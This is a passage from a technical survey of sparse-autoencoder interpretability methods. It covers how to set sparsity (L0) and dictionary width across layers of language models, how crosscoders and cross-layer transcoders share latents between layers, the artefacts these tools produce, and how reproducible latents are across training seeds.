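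Even when $k$ equals the true L0, a TopK SAE will have too few active latents for tokens that contain more features than average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

One experiment initialized an SAE at the correct solution for five features with a true L0 of 2, then trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a positive component of it. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature if the two features were negatively correlated.

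A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was a mixture. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 (4.88), so a researcher who chose between these two by reconstruction would reject the correct one.

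Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong. When tuning L0 during training, it is therefore safer to approach the target from above.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. For a dictionary of $h$ latents with directions $d_i$, they compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

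$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

If two latents each contain some of the same third feature, in amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, and all the features are perpendicular, the cosine between the latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. More mixing therefore raises the average cosine between latents. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

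They then trained SAEs with many values of L0 on layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B and on layers 5, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarity had a clear minimum at the Llama layer, but at layer 5 of Gemma it was almost flat over a wide range and jumped when L0 fell much below 200. Probes restricted to a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. They put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

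The flat stretch makes the measure better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. The measure also agreed less well with probe performance when L0 was high. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so even setting L0 separately for each layer may not suit every latent in a layer.

None of this shows that the best L0 varies with depth. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried only a few layers because a sweep at every layer would have taken too much compute, and they expect no meaningfully different behaviour elsewhere. Their results support using an L0 of about 200 at every layer at least as well as they support tuning each layer separately. However, the curves are so flat that they could easily hide a moderate difference, such as a best L0 of 150 at one layer and 250 at another.

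One of their findings even favours a uniform coefficient. In JumpReLU SAEs trained on the toy data, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. If real layers behave the same way, a single coefficient on rescaled activations could bring each layer close to its own best L0 without tuning.

### A shared budget that moves between layers

More direct evidence about depth comes from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), in which each latent reads the MLP input at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with 360 active latents per token. One version activated 10 latents at every layer. Another ranked the latents of all layers together and kept the top 360. The researchers had scaled each layer's MLP inputs and outputs to the same average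 norm, so overall size can't explain the differences between layers.

With 10 latents per layer, FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. Free allocation shifted latents towards the middle:

| | 10 latents per layer | Free allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents at layer 3 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Active latents at layer 16 | 10 | 14.36 |
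| Active latents at layer 36 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Overall FVU | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that traces back to the prompt through latents without passing through reconstruction errors. Zhuo and colleagues averaged it over 100 prompts.

The improvement in FVU is small. They also found that overall FVU falls roughly as $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active latents per layer. By that rule, free allocation achieves about as much as activating 17% more latents:

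$$\left(\frac{27.64}{27.07}\right)^{1/0.13} \approx 1.17.$$

A uniform budget therefore only slightly worsens average reconstruction, even though FVU differs greatly between layers. The rise in the replacement score is more noticeable, and it matters to anyone who uses the CLT to trace a computation.

Between layers 5 and 27, the number of latents a layer received correlated at 0.85 with its FVU when all layers had equal budgets. This fits the view that layers that are harder to reconstruct need more latents. Layers outside that range fit the pattern much less well. Layer 3, for example, received almost as many latents as layer 16 despite its low FVU.

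The ranking rule helps explain this. It scores a latent by its activation $a$ multiplied by the combined length of everything it writes:

$$s = a\,\sqrt{\sum_{l' \ge l} \|w^{l \to l'}\|^2},$$

where $w^{l \to l'}$ is the latent's decoder vector from its own layer $l$ to layer $l'$. A latent at layer 3 can write to 34 layers, but one at layer 36 can write only to its own. If both have the same activation and write vectors of the same length wherever they can, the latent at layer 3 scores $\sqrt{34}$, or 5.8, times as high. The allocation therefore reflects how many layers a latent can serve as well as how hard its own layer is to reconstruct. Whether latents that write so far ahead describe the model's own computation is a separate dispute.

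Even the version with equal budgets doesn't give the layers equal resources. The reconstruction of layer 1 can use only 10 latents, while layer 16 can use 160 and layer 36 can use all 360. This difference may partly explain the low FVU in the last layer. It also makes the high FVU in the middle more striking, since layer 16 does far worse than layer 1 despite having 16 times as many latents available.

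Free allocation lowered FVU in 27 layers and raised it in the last nine, by up to 2.2 percentage points at layer 35. The best allocation for the model as a whole took latents from these late layers, leaving them with worse dictionaries than uniform allocation did. That is sensible for tracing a computation through the whole model, but a researcher comparing layers would have to take it into account.

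Zhuo and colleagues also trained a JumpReLU version with a single penalty on the total number of active latents, so training could distribute them freely across layers. The allocation was much more uneven, ranging from 1.35 to 28.49 latents per layer, but it peaked at the same layer. The concentration in the middle therefore doesn't depend on the ranking rule. Ordinary transcoders would be a cleaner test of what each layer needs, because each of their latents serves only one layer.

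### Letting software choose the penalty

Another approach is to fix a target L0 and let the training program find the $\lambda$ that produces it at each layer. A suite of JumpReLU SAEs released in 2026 does this for the residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B, a 35-layer open model from Google. Every SAE has 49,152 latents and a target L0 of 500. A controller raises $\lambda$ when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are. At the end of training, the first nine layers looked like this:

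| Layer | Final λ | L0 | Variance explained | Dead latents | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00146 | 493 | 0.913 | 0% | 115 |
| 1 | 0.00125 | 518 | 0.880 | 0% | 98 |
| 2 | 0.00325 | 493 | 0.935 | 34% | 311 |
| 3 | 0.00500 | 11,375 | 0.751 | 40% | 492 |
| 4 | 0.00475 | 806 | 0.965 | 1% | 229 |
| 5 | 0.00500 | 888 | 0.966 | 0% | 246 |
| 6 | 0.00500 | 868 | 0.964 | 0% | 262 |
| 7 | 0.00500 | 1,141 | 0.975 | 1% | 303 |
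| 8 | 0.00500 | 1,151 | 0.972 | 2% | 410 |

Only layers 0 to 2 ended near the target L0, although the developer reports that each layer settles at its own $\lambda$ without manual tuning. The run became unstable at layer 3, and from layer 4 onwards L0 was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the target. In five of the nine layers, $\lambda$ ended at exactly 0.005, which looks like an upper limit in the controller. If so, $\lambda$ stopped there because the controller couldn't raise the penalty any further, not because it had reached a natural balance.

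The scale of the activations may be part of the reason. The squared error and the variance explained determine the variance of each layer's activations, provided both come from the same data. By this calculation, the variance at layer 7 is about 13 times that at layer 0. For a penalty on the number of active latents to have the same effect at layer 7, $\lambda$ would need to be about 13 times as large, but its final value was only 3.4 times as large. Rescaling the activations first might have brought several layers closer to the target, so their different values of $\lambda$ are weak evidence that they need different amounts of sparsity.

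Hitting the target reduced the variance explained at layer 2. An earlier checkpoint explained 98.1% with 847 active latents. By the end of training, L0 had fallen to 493, but the SAE explained only 93.5% of the variance and a third of its latents were dead. The amount of training also varied fivefold between layers. Someone who used these SAEs to compare layers 1 and 7 would be comparing dictionaries that differ in L0, $\lambda$ and training time.

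For the base version of the same model, viv shaw's *gemma-loupe* (2026) instead uses one dictionary width and 100 active latents at all 35 layers. TopK fixes that number directly, so it doesn't depend on a controller reaching its target. However, the targets of 100 and 500 differ by a factor of five for nearly the same model. If a given layer has one best L0 that fine-tuning hardly changes, at least one of these targets must be off by more than a factor of two.

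A less elaborate method is the quadratic penalty that McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2. With $L^*$ as the target and $L_0$ as the number of active latents on a token, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,(L_0 - L^*)^2.$$

This tends to leave L0 above the target. Let $g$ be the error that would return if the SAE used one latent fewer. Training settles roughly where $g$ equals the slope of the penalty, which gives

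$$g = \frac{4\lambda}{L^*}(L_0 - L^*), \qquad L_0 = L^*\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right).$$

The overshoot is largest at layers where an additional latent removes the most error. The same target and $\lambda$ can therefore produce different L0 values at different depths. Zhuo and colleagues used this penalty for their JumpReLU version and ended with 452 active latents instead of 360. They explain that the penalty fades near the target, so the reconstruction loss dominates. The Gemma Scope 2 release labels its SAEs with ranges, such as 90 to 150 active latents, instead of exact values.

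### Why width is harder to tune

Width and L0 can't be tuned independently. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model with 50 features, an SAE with only 25 latents worked best at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11, because it had room only for the 25 most frequent features, and on average 7.6 of these were present at a time. Doubling the width at one layer will probably raise the best L0 there. Trying three widths and five values of L0 at each of 36 layers would take 540 training runs.

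There is also little evidence about how the best width changes with depth. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to a million latents, but they covered the full range only at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Zhuo and colleagues let the number of active latents vary across layers but kept 32,768 latents at each one. They found that doubling the width everywhere lowered overall FVU by about 11%, while doubling the number of active latents lowered it by 9%.

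The number of dead latents evidently depends heavily on the training method, so a layer with many of them may not need a smaller dictionary. Zhuo and colleagues found that 41% of latents were dead in the JumpReLU version and about 3% in the TopK versions, at the same width and on the same model.

Widening an SAE also changes what its latents represent. Lieberum and colleagues describe how one latent in a narrow SAE can split into several more specialised ones in a wider SAE. Suppose a researcher finds 40 latents about chemistry in one layer's SAE, which has 16,000 latents, and 120 in another layer's SAE, which has 65,000. The second layer may represent more chemistry, or its SAE may have divided the same content more finely. Uniform width avoids this ambiguity, so the case for tuning each layer is weaker for width than for L0.

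### Choosing what to hold equal

A researcher who tunes each layer separately has to choose a target, and that choice can determine the layer profile. If they adjust L0 until every layer has the same FVU, the flat FVU curve is a product of the tuning, and the finding is the L0 each layer needed. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of SAE quality, and McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this was still true.

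Dictionaries at different layers can differ greatly in quality even when we match their L0 to compare error. In juiceb0xc0de's Qwen3 suite, for example, variance explained jumped sharply between layers 1 and 2, though L0 was close to 50 at both. If layers contain different numbers of features, an equal L0 will also mix features at some depths and not at others.

Published suites don't always match L0 across layers. *Variation of average L0 across layers*, by sjgerstner, lists the L0 of the sparsest Gemma Scope transcoder for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The website Neuronpedia shows these transcoders by default. Their L0 was 88 at layer 10 and 5 at layer 11. A profile built from the defaults could therefore show a sharp break between these layers merely because of which transcoders were available.

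Matching FVU and comparing the L0 that each layer needs is harder. If a single layer followed the $k^{-0.13}$ rule that Zhuo and colleagues found for overall FVU, halving its FVU from 40% to 20% would take about 200 times as many active latents, or 2,000 instead of 10. That is far beyond the range they tested, but it suggests that no practical number of active latents could bring the middle layers down to the FVU of the early ones. The layers could be matched at a high FVU, but the early layers would then have so few active latents that mixing could be severe. The same FVU can also mean different things at different layers if one direction holds most of the variance.

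The rise in the model's loss is in the same units everywhere, and Lieberum and colleagues made it their primary measure. But it ranks dictionaries differently from FVU. Their SAEs for the residual stream raised the loss more than those for attention and MLP outputs, although FVU was roughly the same. They suggest that errors in the residual stream do more harm because all later layers depend on it, while a single block contributes only a small part of it. The rise in loss is also hard to compare across depths. Some models perform almost as well with a whole deep layer removed, so a transcoder there could reconstruct very little of the MLP output and still raise the loss only slightly.

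A fourth option is to equalise the value of the next latent. To get the lowest total error from a fixed number of active latents, a researcher would keep assigning latents to whichever layer gained most from one more, until the gain was the same everywhere:

$$-\frac{dE_l}{dk_l} = \lambda \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

where $E_l$ is the error at layer $l$ with $k_l$ active latents. This gives more latents to layers where they help most, which aren't necessarily the layers with the largest error. It is also roughly what a penalty on the number of active latents does when $\lambda$ is the same at every layer. Used on rescaled activations, a uniform $\lambda$ thus sets L0 layer by layer, even though the settings are identical. Much of the disagreement between uniform and layer-specific settings is really about whether to fix the price of a latent or the number of latents.

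All of these options rely on reconstruction or loss, and neither guarantees good latents. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34. The Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the true features best, but its reconstruction was poor. Changing L0 also traded off the latents' precision and recall in detecting features.

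Improving different measures of latent quality can even require opposite changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests three widths and three values of $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89 in the widest SAE, but reduced sensitivity to rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average. Changing the width moved that average by only about 1.9 points. The probe results in Gemma and Llama support raising L0 to about 200, while a researcher looking for rare features might want to lower it.

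Instead of choosing one point, a researcher can train SAEs with several values of L0 at each layer and compare the whole curves of error against L0. If one layer's error is lower at every L0, the ranking doesn't depend on the budget. The curves can also cross. Suppose the FVU of layer A is $0.5\,k^{-0.3}$ and that of layer B is $0.3\,k^{-0.1}$:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| FVU with 10 active latents | 25% | 24% |
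| FVU with 100 active latents | 13% | 19% |
| Active latents needed for an FVU of 25% | 10 | 6 |
| Active latents needed for an FVU of 20% | 21 | 58 |

Layer B looks slightly easier with 10 latents, and layer A looks much easier with 100. Comparing the layers at matched FVU has the same problem, because the answer depends on whether the target is 25% or 20%. Only the full curves show that layer A gains more from extra latents.

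Lieberum and colleagues plotted such curves for layers spread through Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using both FVU and the rise in loss at the middle layers. They describe performance as varying smoothly across depth. They trained SAEs at several sparsity levels for each location, which brought their release to more than 2,000 SAEs. A smaller project could train SAEs at three well-separated values of L0 for each layer, which would often be enough to show whether the ranking of the layers changes with L0. When L0 is too low, mixed latents still give lower error, so the comparison is safest at values of L0 where a check such as decoder similarity shows no sign of mixing.

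## The case for one dictionary shared by all layers

Training one SAE per layer produces a separate dictionary for each layer, so latent 512 at layer 5 has no particular relation to latent 512 at layer 6. Tuning each SAE may improve it at its own layer, but researchers still have to match latents across layers. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds share only about half their latents. The alternative is to train one dictionary on all layers and measure how strongly each latent activates at each layer.

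Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features that persist through five layers. MLP blocks combine them into a third feature, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, five for each of the first two features and three for the third. An ideal shared dictionary would need three.

A feature can also be spread over several layers from the start. Neighbouring layers add to the same residual stream, so they can work partly in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on a single layer's output would capture only part of such a feature.

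### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every layer but only one set of latents. Write $x^l$ for the activation at layer $l$. The crosscoder adds up what its encoders read from all the layers, then reconstructs each layer from the same latents:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, x^l + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

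Each latent therefore has one value per token and a separate decoder vector for every layer. With $w_i^l$ as the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \|x^l - \hat{x}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_l \|w_i^l\|_2.$$

The penalty multiplies each latent by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

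The crosscoder's sparsity penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors layer by layer to keep its loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. A latent with a decoder norm of 1 at each of 18 layers adds 18 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as 18 separate SAEs would add for the same content. A researcher could instead join the decoder vectors into one long vector and use its length, $\sqrt{\sum_l \|w_i^l\|^2}$. The same latent would then add only $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, so the crosscoder would get a lower loss just for spreading latents over layers.

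The sum also makes it easier to find latents that belong to particular layers. If a latent has a norm of 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at another raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint length by only 0.005. The joint length therefore penalizes such small norms only slightly, so training is less likely to remove them. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they say the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents for the model as a whole.

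### One dictionary for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. They normalised each layer and searched for the best number of latents at each compute budget.

With the same total number of latents, crosscoders reached a much lower loss than the SAEs. Much of the structure in the layers is therefore redundant, and a shared dictionary can describe it once. But a crosscoder needs encoder and decoder weights for every latent at every layer, so training one with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each. At large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

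The crosscoders' advantage was greatest when Lindsey and colleagues compared error with the number of active latents in the whole model. This is partly because a feature that persists through all 18 layers adds 1 to the crosscoder's L0 but 18 to the SAEs' combined L0. This count is right for someone who wants a short description of the model, but an L0 of 100 means something different for the two tools.

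With each latent restricted to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed roughly linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18. This test therefore didn't reveal a natural number of layers for a latent to span.

The decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents showed the same variety. Most latents had norms that peaked at one layer and decreased on either side. Some decreased abruptly, but many decreased gradually and remained substantial across most or all of the network.

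The directions of the decoder vectors also drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where the norms stayed high, though they were much more stable than chance would predict. One reason may be that MLP blocks pass many features on along a different axis. In a separate crosscoder, trained on the input and output of an MLP block, features present on both sides of the block had only weakly correlated input and output directions. If MLP blocks do change the directions of features in this way, a researcher who follows a fixed direction through the network would lose track of features that are still there.

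Lindsey and colleagues also used decoder norms to compare layers of different models. They trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models and grouped the layers by the latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group, and the late layers formed another. The middle layers of the smallest model were separate from those of the two larger models.

### Reading a decoder-norm profile

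A decoder-norm profile plots $\|w_i^l\|$ against $l$, usually rescaled so that its highest point is 1. The profile depends on how the researcher normalised each layer before training.

Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3 at layer A and 6 at layer B whenever it is present. Ordinary activations have length 10 at A and 40 at B, but one token in 1,000 at A has a massive activation of length 1,000. The mean norms are then about 11 at A and 40 at B, while the root mean squared norms are about 33 and 40.

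The L1 penalty changes these lengths too. Let $a_l$ be the length of the feature's contribution after rescaling, and $c_l$ the length that the crosscoder reconstructs, which is the latent's value times its decoder norm. If the latent already points in the right direction at both layers, $c_l$ is $a_l$ minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative, just as for a latent in an ordinary SAE. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty removes up to 0.1 at each layer:

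| Each layer divided by | $a$ at layer A | $a$ at layer B | $c$ at layer A | $c$ at layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Its mean norm | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Its root mean squared norm | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

The same feature appears twice as strong at layer B as at layer A in the raw activations, peaks at layer A after division by the mean norm, and seems to exist only at layer B after division by the root mean squared norm. Both normalisations are common. If the penalty were the joint length, $c$ would be smaller than $a$ by the same factor at both layers. The penalty would then not distort the profile, but the choice of norm would still move the peak.

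Normalisation can also make a constant contribution appear to fade. Suppose one layer writes a feature into the residual stream and no later layer changes it. If the stream's norm grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, the feature's normalised length halves in 16 layers. This could explain part of the gradual fading that Lindsey and colleagues saw, but not the abrupt drops or the rise before the peak.

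Multiplying the decoder norms by each layer's scaling factor gives the profile in raw units, which shows how much of the feature is in the stream. The normalised profile shows the feature's share of the layer. This is usually closer to what the next block processes, but when tokens with massive activations inflate the scaling factor, the normalised profile understates the share for ordinary tokens.

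A similar shift occurs between models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on a base model and its chat version. The chat model's activations had larger norms, which shifted the whole distribution of relative decoder norms towards the chat model, including the norms for latents that both models share.

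### Where latents read and where they write

Decoder norms show where a latent writes, but a latent's value depends on its encoder, which may read from far fewer layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured both for crosscoders trained on eight middle layers. For a latent $i$ with a score $s_i^l$ at each layer, they define its coherence as

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_l s_i^l}{\max_l s_i^l}.$$

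Coherence ranges from 1, if a single layer has the entire score, to 8, if all layers have equal scores. Norm coherence uses each layer's decoder norm as its score, while functional coherence uses the average relative change in the latent's value when the researcher sets that layer's activations to zero. In Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence only about 2.

Demou and colleagues' measurement doesn't quite establish their conclusion that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn cross-layer features. If a feature persists through all eight layers, an encoder can get the same value by reading one layer as by reading all eight at an eighth of the strength. Functional coherence would be 1 for a latent that reads one layer and 8 for a latent that reads all eight, though both detect the same feature. The paper also describes no rescaling of the layers before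 training, so layers whose activation vectors have larger norms could dominate the encoder's sum.

They also report weaker results on tasks. In one test, they picked the single latent that best separated two classes of text and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also tried two changes to the crosscoder. Factorisation builds every latent's weights at all layers from a common set of components. Masking hides each layer from the encoder with 5% probability per token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct it. The table gives F1 averaged over six tasks.

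| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did much worse than separate SAEs in three of the four models. They also reconstructed the activations less accurately in all four, with more than twice the squared error in Gemma 2 2B. This is consistent with the lower loss that Lindsey and colleagues found, because their comparison held the total number of latents equal. Demou and colleagues report using the same settings for both tools, including 16,384 latents and 64 active ones per token, so a crosscoder had as many latents for eight layers as an SAE had for one.

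The factorised version had a higher F1 than the separate SAEs in every model, so a shared dictionary doesn't have to produce poor latents. But the higher F1 doesn't seem to come from spreading latents over more layers. In Pythia 410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking doubled functional coherence but lowered F1.

Masking also lets the researcher directly control how widely latents seem to spread across layers. Raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased average functional coherence from about 2 to about 4 in the same model. A claim that features typically draw on two layers, or on four, can therefore depend on this training setting.

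### One direction for every layer

The multi-layer SAE is another way to share a dictionary. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single ordinary TopK SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate training example. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* standardises the activations and uses the fraction of variance unexplained as the reconstruction loss, because plain squared error would have given more weight to the layers with the longest vectors.

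| | Crosscoder | Multi-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a feature the same at two layers | it is active on the same tokens | it has the same direction |
| Values of a latent for one token | one for all layers | one for each layer |
| Source of the layer profile | decoder norms | activations at each layer |

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the layers' activations into one long vector, as a crosscoder does, but dropped the idea. Each latent then had only one value per token, so they could not plot how its activity changes from layer to layer. They also doubted that one set of latents should describe a token both in early layers, where its vector mostly encodes the token itself, and in later layers, where attention has added context.

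In three small Pythia models, the multi-layer SAE reconstructed each layer about as well as an SAE trained on that layer alone. The fraction of variance unexplained was about 0.1 in the Pythia models but 0.21 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.30 in Llama 3.2 3B.

Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. For a single token, however, most latents were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. To measure this, they treated each latent's activity as a distribution over layers:

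$$P(L = l \mid t, i) = \frac{z_i(x^{l,t})}{\sum_{m} z_i(x^{m,t})},$$

where $z_i(x^{l,t})$ is the value of latent $i$ for token $t$ at layer $l$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at one layer only. On a single token, it averaged roughly 1% to 10% of the same latent's variance over all tokens. Pooled over tokens, by contrast, a typical latent had 54% to 88% of the variance for the dictionary as a whole.

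This could happen because a feature's direction rotates between layers, so a latent with a fixed direction matches it in some layers and another latent matches it in later ones. The limit of 32 active latents per layer may exaggerate the effect, because a latent that drops from 32nd to 33rd place is recorded as absent.

To allow for drift, Lawson and colleagues applied a tuned lens, a learned linear map that translates each layer's activations towards the basis of the final layer, and expected latents to stay active across more layers. For single tokens, the spread across layers increased relative to each latent's total, but pooled over tokens it fell to between 37% and 41% of the variance for the whole dictionary. Researchers train a tuned lens to match the model's final predictions, so it does not necessarily align the directions of individual features.

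The dictionary could also have contained several copies of one feature, each for a different range of layers. Lawson and colleagues checked for pairs of latents with similar directions and found only slightly more such pairs than among random vectors, and far fewer than in a test dictionary to which they had added noisy copies. This result rules out a large number of near-duplicates, but not copies whose directions differ greatly.

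### Latents that look exclusive to one layer

The penalty can give a feature a decoder norm of zero in a layer where the feature is present, so a zero norm doesn't prove that the feature is absent. Adding the norms separately "encourages feature exclusivity", according to a 2025 note on comparing models with crosscoders, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

Minder and colleagues identify two ways this misleads. In complete shrinkage, a feature contributes less to one model than to the other, and the L1 penalty pushes the smaller decoder vector to zero, as happened at layer A in the last row of the numerical example. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the feature has a value of $z$ and a decoder norm of 1 in both models. One shared latent adds $\lambda z(1 + 1)$ to the loss, and two exclusive latents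 add $\lambda z + \lambda z$, so the penalty is the same either way.

A feature that persists through 18 layers adds the same sparsity penalty whether one latent covers all of them or 18 latents cover one each. Summing the penalty over layers, which makes a crosscoder comparable with separate SAEs, therefore does not directly encourage sharing latents. The main pressure to share comes from the limited number of latents, so a wider dictionary may well contain more latents that look specific to one layer.

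To detect such artefacts, Minder and colleagues calculated how much the direction of each apparently chat-only latent would help to explain the base model's activations. They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with a target L0 of 100. With the L1 penalty, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents failed the test. With BatchTopK, which doesn't directly penalise decoder norms, most passed. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents use two of the limited number of activations it allows.

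Minder and colleagues compared models at a single layer and did not test whether the same errors occur across layers. Testing this would require adapting their check, which uses a latent's direction in the chat model to explain the base model's activations. That works if both models represent the feature in nearly the same direction. Feature directions drift across layers, so the check could miss a feature that another layer represents in a different direction.

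Delisle and Tan provide some evidence about layers. They trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia 1.4B and counted a latent as exclusive if one layer had more than 90% of its total decoder norm. With the summed penalty, the result depended heavily on $\lambda$:

| λ | L0 | Exclusive to layer 12 | Exclusive to layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
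| 0.01 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |

Training with the joint length as the penalty, or with TopK, produced no exclusive latents. The same two layers therefore appear to have 28%, 1% or no exclusive latents, depending on the objective and its coefficient.

If complete shrinkage were the only cause, we would expect the opposite trend with $\lambda$, since a stronger penalty should push more decoder vectors to zero. Perhaps the weakest penalty allows many minor latents that serve only one layer. Delisle and Tan also measured the norms in raw activation units, so if vectors are longer at layer 16, the count will be biased towards that layer.

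### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can have the opposite problem. Their latents may span too many layers and skip steps that the model performs. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and others show this with a toy model whose computation they know exactly.

The toy model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer computes the parts of the XORs, and the second combines them. Under strong sparsity pressure, the CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any latents at the second. Its first-layer latents worked like a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer represented the two steps separately.

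This happens because the CLT's objective favors a few early latents that write far ahead over a chain of latents that follows the model's own steps. TopK counts an active latent once, however many layers it writes to. If the penalty uses the joint length of the decoder vectors, a latent that writes equally to $N$ layers is penalized only $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as one that writes to a single layer, whereas $N$ separate latents would be penalized $N$ times as much.

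Lange and others suggest using the summed norms instead, which would remove the lower penalty for features that span many layers. But summing the norms can make shared features look exclusive, so neither choice provides a neutral measure of how many layers a feature spans.

In real models the evidence is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. When the researchers traced predictions in Gemma 2 2B back to individual latents, nearly all of the contribution in a CLT came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth. Someone using the CLT alone might conclude that the model does most of its computation in the early layers. However, the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3 had the most active latents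 in the middle layers.

The two tools can also suggest different mechanisms for the same prediction. When Gemma 2 2B completed a well-known software licence from memory, per-layer transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, plus a few specific to the licence. The CLT showed little more than a lookup from the words of the licence to the next word. The verb latents also responded to other texts, and changing their strength altered the verb form the model predicted, which supports the per-layer account. However, nobody knows the true computation, so the CLT could still be right about how the model handles this text.

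Per-layer transcoders aren't guaranteed to be a faithful reference either. Another 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy model that computes absolute values to show that transcoders in general can match a computation's results with a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that a causal account based on latents that jump across layers probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. A CLT's agreement with a model's outputs therefore isn't enough to establish which layer performs a computation.

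### Whether a second run finds the same latents

A shared dictionary provides a common set of latents for comparing layers within one training run. Comparing results between runs also requires the same latents to appear in each run, and the most important ones often don't.

Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders with three seeds on four pairs of activations from Pythia 1.4B. They ranked latents by how much the reconstruction error rose when they removed each one, then checked how many of the top 50 had a close match in another run. They also tried leaving the first principal component of each input out of what the crosscoder has to learn and adding it back afterwards.

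| Pair of activations | Standard | Separate output scale for each input | First principal component bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 twice | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% |
| Layer 12 twice, one copy with its first component doubled | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% |
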